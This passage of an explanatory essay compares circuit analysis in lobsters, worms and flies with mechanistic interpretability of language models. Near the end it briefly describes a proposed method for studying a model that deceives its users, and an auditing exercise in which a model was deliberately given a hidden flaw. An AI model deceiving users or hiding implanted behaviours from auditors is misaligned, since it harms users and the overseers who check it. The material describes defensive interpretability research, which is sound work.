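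Later research answers his first reason best. The snail experiment identified a set of neurons that is enough to produce a rhythm, and the members of the pyloric circuit are known. Marder and colleagues also doubt that a complete list of members matters so much. The traditional tests for membership were whether a neuron is active in time with the rhythm and whether disturbing it resets the rhythm, but a sensory neuron can pass both without being necessary for the rhythm. They think studying how a circuit works is more productive than arguing about its boundary.

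The improved pyloric models partly resolve Selverston's complaint about data, since they were developed through something close to his own programme. His complaint about theory has lasted longer, and in 2005 Marder and colleagues still described as rudimentary the understanding of how cellular mechanisms produce circuit function. Selverston's standard of complete understanding is also very demanding. A researcher can explain why the LP neuron fires after the PD neurons without being able to predict every effect of every change.

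### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Even with perfect data from one lobster, a researcher might not know what matters in lobsters generally. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) explored this problem by simulating the pyloric circuit with three model cells. One stood for the AB and PD neurons together, one for the LP neuron and one for all the PY neurons. They had five versions of each of the first two cells and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations. They also varied the strengths of seven synapses. Four could take five different strengths and three could take six, so the total number of circuits was

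$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

The strengths ranged from nothing to a level at which the synapse almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage while it is active.

| Result | Number of circuits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cells burst in the pyloric order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features of the rhythm also fell within the natural range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

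The 15 features included the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Prinz and colleagues defined the natural range as values within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters.

The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and most synapses could take any of the tested strengths. This is degeneracy in a circuit whose parts a researcher can list on one page. When the researchers chose one successful circuit and looked for others that matched it to within 10 per cent on every feature, they still found hundreds with widely differing synapses. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their cells differed.

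Degeneracy limits what an experiment on one animal can show about others. For example, a rhythm might need the strengths of two synapses to total at least 60. One animal has strengths of 100 and 3, and another has 3 and 100. Cutting the first synapse stops the rhythm in the first animal but not in the second. The synapse's causal contribution differs between the two animals, although their behaviour and wiring diagrams were the same before the cut.

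However, the successful circuits had some things in common. The synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of them, although the tested strengths went up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters. The length of the cycle depended largely on which version of the combined AB and PD cell a circuit contained. Prinz and colleagues could find these patterns only by comparing many working circuits, and the patterns are more useful for understanding the rhythm than the exact settings of any one circuit.

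The simulations show that widely different circuits could produce the rhythm, but not that lobsters actually have such different circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, including Selverston, questioned the conclusion on the basis of their own experiments and models. They also questioned whether large databases of models are a suitable way to answer such a question. Prinz and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that a real circuit has to work under many chemical conditions, and that some of their successful models might fail when those conditions change. As evidence for such differences, they cite measurements in which the same membrane current in the same identifiable neuron varied severalfold between animals.

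### How one circuit produces many rhythms

The chemical conditions change because of neuromodulation, in which substances such as dopamine and serotonin alter how neurons and synapses work. More than 100 axons from elsewhere reach the 30 neurons of the stomatogastric ganglion, and by about 1990 biologists had found twelve transmitters in those axons. Harris-Warrick reports that cutting off these inputs usually stops the pyloric rhythm. Adding dopamine, serotonin or the related octopamine can restart it, but each produces a rhythm with its own speed and timing.

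Harris-Warrick distinguishes three ways in which this happens. First, a substance can silence a neuron or activate a silent one, which changes the set of neurons that takes part. A substance can also slow the rhythm through neurons that it doesn't affect. In one experiment, proctolin made one neuron oscillate, and three neurons that proctolin didn't affect slowed the oscillation through their electrical connections to that neuron.

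The second way is to change the strength of synapses, which in one case reverses the sign of a connection. PD neurons affect a neuron called IC through a chemical synapse, which inhibits IC, and an electrical synapse, which excites IC when the PD neurons are excited. Suppose the chemical effect is $-4$ and the electrical effect is $+3$, for a total of $-1$. If dopamine halves the chemical effect, the total becomes $+1$. If octopamine doubles it, the total becomes $-5$. These numbers are invented, but dopamine and octopamine do have these opposite effects on the real connection, and the wiring diagram is the same under both.

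The third way is to change a neuron's input-output rule. A brief pulse of current normally causes no spikes in the ganglion's DG neuron, but after a certain sensory neuron has been active, the same pulse sets off a long burst. To find out which effects occur inside single cells, Harris-Warrick and his colleagues isolated pyloric neurons and added dopamine. One type began to burst rhythmically, two types fell silent, and the rest fired steadily, so nobody could have predicted dopamine's effect on one type from its effect on another.

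These experiments partly support the isolation claim. Testing each neuron alone revealed how it responds to each substance, but the researchers knew which substances to add only because they had studied the inputs to the ganglion. Without those substances, an isolated AB neuron doesn't burst, and nothing would suggest that it is the pacemaker.

### Measured signals in the worm

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The most thoroughly studied is that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It gives researchers much of what Jonas and Kording had for the microprocessor, but not the state of each part over time or the rule each part follows.

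In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues compared the worm's wiring with the signals that travel through it. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded the others using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. With 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met their strict standard for a reliable response.

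A signal can reach a neuron by any route through the network, so the measured response, like an entry of $(I-W)^{-1}$, includes indirect effects that a count of synapses leaves out. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the connections from the connectome, used gene activity to estimate which ones excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about how the neurons behave.

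Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses, but overall agreement was poor. The simulation's $R^2$ was below 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor as long as the model could use only connections in the wiring diagram.

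Part of the explanation is that neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have almost no effect on three particular types of neuron. In the experiment, all three responded strongly. Their responses were weak or absent in mutant worms that can't release these chemicals properly. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, often within seconds.

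The researchers also tried to predict which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured signals did best. This test concerned individual neurons, and predicting a worm's behaviour from its overall dynamics is a separate matter.

The results don't prove that the wiring is a poor guide in a healthy, moving worm, because the animals were immobile and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible also made them sluggish. Wrong assumptions about the simulated neurons could also have caused some of the disagreement. But the responses to RID don't depend heavily on those assumptions, because the synaptic paths from RID to the three types are indirect and so weak that they appear in only one of four mapped worms.

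Later models have the same problem. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, simulates a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards, and predicts the level at which each neuron settles when another is stimulated. With no stimulus, the forward neurons settle at higher levels than the reversal neurons, which suggests a bias towards moving forwards. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, used a simulation to predict which groups of neurons become synchronised. The predicted groups differ meaningfully from those found in the measured signals, although the two datasets don't cover the same neurons. The simulation leaves out signalling beyond the synapse.

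### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

Wiring has been a much better guide to how fruit flies see motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers used the connectome to set which neurons were connected and by how many synapses, and used the transmitters and receptors that the cells produce to estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits.

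The model's neurons are very simple. Each has one electrical compartment, adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and passes on a signal only when its voltage is above a threshold. All neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and reaction time, and every synapse from one type to another has the same strength. These assumptions reduced the unknowns to 734, compared with more than a million if the connections had been unknown.

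The researchers found the missing numbers by training the model to estimate how the image was moving at each point in video sequences, without using recordings of neural activity. Because the model can do this task with different sets of numbers, they trained 50 versions, focused on the ten that did it best, and compared the results with 26 earlier experimental studies.

Taken together, the ten models correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to light increasing or to light decreasing for all 32 types whose preference was known. They also correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons as detectors of moving bright and dark edges. In the model, a T4 neuron prefers one direction largely because of the timing of inhibition relative to excitation, as in the mouse retina. But some predictions were wrong. For example, the best group of models mispredicted how a type called Tm4 responds to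 a brief flash.

Removing ingredients from the model showed what each had contributed:

| What the model had | Which light changes neurons prefer | Which directions T4 and T5 prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed wiring and training on the task | Predicted well | Predicted well |
| Detailed wiring, with random values for the unknowns | Predicted well | Predicted poorly |
| Training on the task, with wiring known only between types | Predicted poorly | Predicted poorly |

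The perfect score for light preferences is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it seems, since the wiring and the signs of the connections were nearly enough to produce it. The direction selectivity result is stronger evidence, but it also shows that the wiring was not enough by itself. The researchers had to specify the circuit's task, which nobody knows precisely for most of the brain.

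Differences between cells also mattered. When the researchers treated all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another, the predictions became about as bad as those from random settings. The model therefore supports the conclusion that individual neurons in this system can be very simple as long as the types differ in the right ways. It doesn't support the stronger claim that only the connections matter.

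The 50 versions also disagreed about one subtype of T4. In some versions the cell preferred upward motion, which is correct, in some it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. In the versions where it preferred downward motion, two neurons that inhibit the T4 cell had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter who measured only the T4 cell could reject these versions and also learn about the two inhibitory neurons.

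The fly result does not directly contradict the worm result, because Lappalainen and colleagues tested preferences within one well-studied system that repeats the same wiring about 700 times, while Randi and colleagues tested the size of responses across most of a worm's head. The fly's sparse wiring may also have helped. Lappalainen and colleagues separately tested artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, training copies that shared a network's connections but not their strengths. When each network had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the correlation between activity in the copy and in the original was 0.85, but at 80 per cent it was only 0.38. When they added a rough estimate of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of connectivity.

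In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, published the same year, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to propose that six other types of cell detect the orientation of lines and edges, and so help the fly see shapes. These were predictions for later experiments to test.

### Wiring plus a few recordings

Most circuits don't have a known task to train on, so researchers need another way to find the neurons' missing properties. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a theory of which solutions remain possible when researchers know the connections but not the physiology of each neuron.

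*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran, 2024) presents a theory based on two artificial networks. The "teacher" stands for the real nervous system. The "student" has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, which training adjusts until the student reproduces the teacher's activity. Beiran reported that the connectome often isn't enough to determine the activity, even when the network performs a specific task. But recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, so that the student also predicts the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

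Two neurons in a loop show how this is possible. Suppose each excites the other with a known strength of 0.5, and each multiplies its total input by an unknown amount, $g_1$ or $g_2$:

$$x_1 = g_1(h_1 + 0.5\,x_2), \qquad x_2 = g_2(h_2 + 0.5\,x_1)$$

An experimenter can record only the first neuron. Its activity settles at 2 whether an outside input of 1 goes to it or to the second neuron. Only $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 2$ fit both results. From these values, the experimenter can predict that the second neuron's activity is 2 when the first neuron receives the input and 4 when the second receives it.

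This works because the first neuron's activity includes signals that have passed through the second. If the only connection ran from the first neuron to the second, recording the first would provide no information about $g_2$. The interactions that make a neuron hard to treat in isolation can therefore make a recording of it more informative about the rest of the circuit. But the calculation requires the right connections and form of equation. If a drifting chemical also linked the two neurons and the equations omitted it, the calculation would give exact but wrong values.

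Even an accurate model may not predict activity for long. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) studies student networks used to recover a teacher network's connections from its activity. When the teacher's connections are strong enough, its activity becomes chaotic, so tiny differences grow. If an error doubles at each step, an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. A student could therefore have nearly perfect connections and still fail to predict each neuron's activity a short time later.

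### Models of a whole brain

Researchers now have the wiring of an entire adult fly brain and can simulate all of it. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, describes what such simulations assume. A common kind uses the textbook neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues could imitate with one hidden unit, which has no dendrites and no distinctive responses. Researchers predict each neuron's transmitter to infer whether its connections excite or inhibit. They calculate the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, although strength is probably not simply proportional to that number.

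The review concludes that these simplifications limit the models to predicting the behaviour of populations rather than single cells. It describes the result as a twin of the wiring in one assumed state, rather than of a living brain whose connections and chemistry change. In a loop, an error in a single sign could turn reinforcing feedback into opposing feedback. The models also leave out individual properties like those of the lobster's neurons, which burst, rebound and respond differently under dopamine.

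Researchers can still use a whole-brain model to test whether the brain divides into parts that they could study separately. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* examines how activity would spread through the fly's connections. It finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons describe the dynamics best, and that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. Yet graph analyses of the fly's wiring find short paths between almost any two neurons, which on their own might suggest that everything affects everything else.

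Both findings can be true, because a short path may carry almost no signal. If each of four connections passes on a tenth of the activity it receives, only 1/10,000 of the original activity reaches the end. The modelled fly brain would then be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with small circuits rather than single neurons as its nearly independent parts. Researchers will have to stimulate neurons in the living brain and measure how far the effects spread, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm, to learn whether it is also nearly decomposable.

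## Single units in artificial neural networks

Simulations of the fly brain rely on guesses about the strength of each connection and leave out much of the brain's chemistry. An artificial network has no such gaps. Anyone with a copy can read the weight of every connection and the activity of every unit, and can change one number and run the same input again. The network's designers also chose the rule each unit follows, so nobody has to infer it from recordings.

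Much of the recent research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and pass it through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Within a layer, a block called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) contains the units. Signals run only forwards during a single prediction, so no unit can influence its own input.

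In many current models, each unit calculates two weighted sums of the list $x$ and multiplies them, after passing the first through a fixed function called SiLU:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first sum works as a gate. If it is 3 and the second sum is $-2$, the unit's activation $h$ is about $-5.7$. If the first sum is $-3$ instead, the gate is nearly closed and $h$ is only about 0.3. The unit then adds $h$ times a fixed list of numbers to the running list.

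The isolation claim is true of these units if "function" means the input-output rule, but that rule explains very little. It describes how the unit turns thousands of numbers into one, but we need the earlier layers to know what those numbers represent and the later layers to know what the result is useful for.

### Units with one meaning and units with several

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues argued that many units in an image-recognition network detect recognisable things, and that the weights between these units form circuits a person can read. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, gives the example of a car detector that responds when wheel detectors are active below the rest of the car. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, where Olah went on to lead this kind of research, known as mechanistic interpretability.

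The same network contained units that fitted the picture badly. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. Such units appeared to be the norm in language models, where Anthropic (2022) reported that units seemed rarely to correspond to one clean feature of the input.

In a 2023 study of a small one-layer language model, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year, which generated explanations automatically, found only about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

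### Three features in two units

The leading explanation for units with several apparent meanings was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this is only one possible explanation. Such a unit could also track a single useful quantity that people don't recognise.

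Two units are enough to store three features. Suppose both can take negative values, and the patterns for features A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When unit 1 reads $-0.5$, the feature could be B or C, so its activity has no single meaning. But a later unit can recover each feature by weighting the two activities to match that feature's pattern. For B, the weights are $-0.5$ and 0.87. If the features are present in amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$, the result is

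$$-0.5\,x_1 + 0.87\,x_2 = b - 0.5a - 0.5c$$

The last two terms are interference from the other features. If only B is present, the readings for A, B and C are $-0.5$, 1 and $-0.5$, and a later unit that ignores negative values picks out B. If A and B are both present, their readings are both 0.5. If all three are present in equal amounts, both units are at zero and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works best when few features are present at once.

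Feature A's pattern happens to lie along unit 1, so someone who ignored negative values might call unit 1 an A detector. Rotating all three patterns by the same angle would make that description wrong without changing any of the three readings.

In a larger layer of 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here, so the layer can hold many more than 1,000 features as long as most are absent at any moment. The mixed neurons in the brain's population codes also carried information jointly, but superposition adds the idea that there are more features than units.

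### Whether features are better parts than units

To find such patterns in a real network, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \cdots$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction for feature $k$, and $f_k$ is how much of that feature is present, which is zero for most features at any moment. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though he suspects even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Some features are surprisingly specific, such as "genres of music that express discontent". When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and causally affect the model's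 output.

However, the sum is only approximate. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces one layer's activity. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on those features would have missed whatever accounted for the lost performance.

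Features can also interact in a way that units don't. Suppose unit 1 in the example passes on its activity only when that activity is positive. It then passes on 1 when feature A is present alone, nothing when feature B is present alone, and 0.5 when both are present. Adding B therefore lowers the output by 0.5 when A is present but changes nothing when A is absent. This happens because the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so units have fixed input-output rules but features generally don't.

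Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits described by the activations of an MLP block's units were about 100 times smaller than circuits described by the list of numbers the block adds to the running total. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, the main directions in which activity varies gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single units did.

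Learned features often describe the information in a layer better than single units do. Units have an advantage in explaining how the network calculates its next step, because they are pieces of the network itself and their connections are known. A learned feature might be a pattern that an observer can read but no later layer uses.

### The return to single units

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata returned to the circuit that had introduced the idea of superposition, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. The circuit had seemed to show an image-recognition network storing a car feature across units for dogs, so that later units could recover it. Cammarata says that no later unit reads that combination. When he retrained the network with modern architectural improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer were easy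 to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. A unit's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. From preliminary checks of one model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He argues that many apparently unrelated jobs develop from one another during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

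Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. Critics doubt that it changes much. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

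The same summary reports Cammarata's new explanation that the famous cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both. That could be right, but almost any two images share some shape, so an explanation found after the fact needs a further test, such as showing the unit V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. Applying the same methods to an untrained network would also help. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

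Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide stronger evidence, because they tested whether descriptions of units could predict anything. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, had AI agents write a short description of each unit in a language model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report three results:

- A judge model that read the description could tell whether the unit would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
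- When the researchers silenced a unit and replaced it with activity simulated from its description, they recovered 73 per cent of the damage that any replacement could have repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
- The descriptions were good enough for writing new text that made units fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first figure is easy to overrate, for much the same reason as the whisker model's AUROC scores. If a unit fires strongly in only one of every 1,000 passages, most of the passages such a judge picked out would be false alarms. The other two results are more impressive because a vague description would be unlikely to achieve either.

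Even this success only partly supports the isolation claim, because Tigges and colleagues studied units one at a time but not apart from their network. To work out a unit's functions, they traced which earlier units drive it and how later ones use its output. Some units remained polysemantic, and the researchers could separate their functions by the other parts of the network involved in each.

### What a unit adds to the output

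A unit can be harder to understand from the inputs that activate it than from its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. Someone who looked only at these texts might think the unit had two unrelated meanings, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention the name John.

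To identify what a unit contributed, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction in a middle layer into words. It does this by estimating how small changes in that layer affect the model's later output and averaging these effects over many tokens. Some tokens give very noisy estimates that corrupt the average, so a translation can be wrong (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

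This result doesn't show that 99 per cent of units have a single meaning, because the test counts only cases in which a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once. It misses units that contribute them at different times. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards that researchers use for a single-meaning unit, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, playing one causal role and having a short description. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. The John unit doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it comes close to playing one causal role.

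Selectivity also depends on which inputs reach a unit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of units. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that units in such groups look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the units look almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialisation in those two models therefore came from the sorting, a network effect that leaves each unit's rule unchanged. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

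### Removing parts of a model

Experimenters can silence any set of units exactly, without the leaks and side effects of experiments on tissue, but the results can still be misleading. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units. Those units generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across many units but still readable. Silencing them one at a time would have made most seem irrelevant.

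There are two reasons why a model might survive the loss of a component. Other components may already have been doing the same job, or they may do more once it is gone. Transformers have a built-in source of the second effect, because they rescale the running list before each block by dividing every entry by

$$\sqrt{\text{average of the squared entries}}$$

Suppose a list has two entries. The first is 4, with two units contributing 2 each, and supports the right answer. The second is 3 and concerns something else. Rescaling turns the first entry into 1.13. Silencing one of the two units cuts that entry from 4 to 2, which would become 0.57 at the original scale. But the model now divides by a smaller number because the whole list has shrunk, so the entry becomes 0.78. Rescaling has made up about 39 per cent of the loss, although the remaining unit is no more active than before. An experimenter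 who measured only the rescaled value would underestimate the silenced unit's contribution.

Arora and colleagues used a pair of tests that can detect backups. They looked for the units that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should be "does" rather than "do", despite the plural noun in between. Let $m$ be the strength of the model's preference for the correct form. The first test fixes every unit outside a proposed circuit $C$ at its average activity and calculates

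$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that all the units are fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1. The second test, called completeness, fixes the circuit and leaves the other units free to respond. A perfect score is now 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the job.

Both tests matter in cases like the animal in which either of two neurons could move the muscle. A circuit containing only neuron A would get a perfect score of 1 for faithfulness, but it would also score 1 for completeness, the worst result, because neuron B could still produce the movement. In Llama, about 200 units scored nearly perfectly on both tests, so the other units provided very little backup for this task. The tests left attention working normally and kept the fixed units at their averages rather than at zero.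 The 200 units are therefore enough to control the choice of verb in an otherwise working model, but they could not produce the sentence on their own.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing aims to show which parts produced an answer and in what order. Amodei describes an Anthropic example in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to activate "Austin". Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit made of units in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Small groups of units represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

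A trace of this kind can show that the model used an intermediate step, which its written answer might not reveal. If the parts are learned features, however, the trace includes an error term for everything the features failed to capture. The method used by Arora and colleagues avoids this error term by using units, but to estimate each unit's influence it replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for one particular input. It also treats the attention pattern as given, so the trace can show what passed from "Dallas" to a later token but not why the later token drew on "Dallas". The whisker models had a similar limitation, since they took the activity of the surrounding cells from recordings.

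A circuit found on one kind of input may not work on another. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, carried out one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The number of parts is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the groups of units the router chose, and the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 models and counted the units each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has many more units, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

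These figures are consistent with the 200 units for verb agreement, because choosing between "does" and "do" is a small part of predicting a token and the 286,000 units cover everything else as well. A small set of units can therefore explain a narrow behaviour even if explaining the whole model takes many more. The 2.9 per cent rise may also correspond to a noticeable drop in ability, since improving a model whose loss is already low takes a great deal of extra training.

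Another approach is to build networks that are easier to trace. Arora and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gao and colleagues that trains a model to have sparse circuits from the start. Sparsity reduces the number of paths to trace. If every unit takes input from 1,000 others, tracing one unit's activity back through two layers means following a million paths, compared with only 100 if each unit takes input from 10. However, explaining such a network doesn't directly explain the densely connected models already in use.

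### Explaining one condition at a time

One of the developers of the whisker method has suggested a different way to keep explanations short. Instead of trying to explain everything a language model does, researchers would choose one condition that matters and look for the simplest rule that works there. To study deception, for example, they might proceed as follows:

1. Collect many situations in which deceiving the user would help the model achieve its goal.
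2. Record the model's internal activity and whether it deceives.
3. Search for the smallest set of features that predicts the deception.
4. Use the resulting rule to work out how the deception comes about.

This sequence helped reduce a detailed cortical neuron to a weighted count of its recent inputs. The developer had not tried it on a language model. But research on verb agreement follows a similar strategy, and its success suggests that at least some narrow behaviours have short explanations.

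The analogy is weakest at the third step. The researchers could group a neuron's thousands of inputs by distance and recency because synapses have a natural order in space and time, but the numbers inside a language model have no such obvious order. Someone would first have to choose units, features or some other grouping, which brings back the question of what the parts are. Features that predict deception well may not cause it, so researchers would also have to change those features and check that the deception changes too.

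High accuracy would again mean little if the behaviour is rare, and researchers must already know which condition to study before they can use the method. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that this research was originally intended partly to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. A rule fitted to familiar cases of deception may fail on a new kind, just as the whisker rule could not predict bursts.

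Narrow explanations can still be useful. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors. The detectors generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given a model, which partly answers the worry about unexpected behaviour.

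### Whether bottom-up explanation will succeed

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott argue that explaining models from their smallest parts is probably a mistake. They compare it to predicting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights can fill terabytes, into a paragraph. They add that a simplified explanation would lose the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.

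Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is that the field has a record of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, for example, a unit seemed to respond to one clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers used another set of texts. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can find and adjust without first explaining the connections between them.

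Amodei had published the opposite forecast a month earlier. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of faults in a model, and said he would bet strongly that researchers would achieve it within 5 to 10 years. Part of his evidence was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. He worried more that AI would advance too quickly for the research to keep up.

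The argument about unusual cases is the hardest for Amodei to answer, because tests like the one on verb agreement measure average performance on ordinary sentences. Another of Hendrycks and Hiscott's arguments is weaker. They say that models often behave much the same when whole layers are removed, and infer that individual components offer far less insight than their organisation does. But if a component has a definite function and a backup, removing it would change little. Results have also improved since they wrote. In tests from 2026, Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of units predicted the units' activity on new text.

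The large laboratories have nevertheless moved away from trying to explain whole models in this way. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure progress on. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at different levels of abstraction.

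Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Real incidents have also made it necessary to find out why a particular model acted as it did. Neither reason rules out a full explanation from the parts, and Amodei's 5 to 10 years have barely begun. But Amodei also gave Anthropic a nearer goal, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The company is now pursuing that kind of result without first fully explaining the components.

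## Whether the whole can be understood from its parts

Researchers can have every weight of a language model and still be unable to explain most of what it does. It is tempting to conclude that the whole is more than its parts. But that phrase could deny any of three claims:

1. **Determination:** the parts and their relations fix what the whole does.
2. **Computation:** someone who knew the parts and relations could calculate what the whole does.
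3. **Understanding:** someone could grasp from the parts and relations how the whole does it, in a form compact enough to use and good enough to predict the effects of changes.

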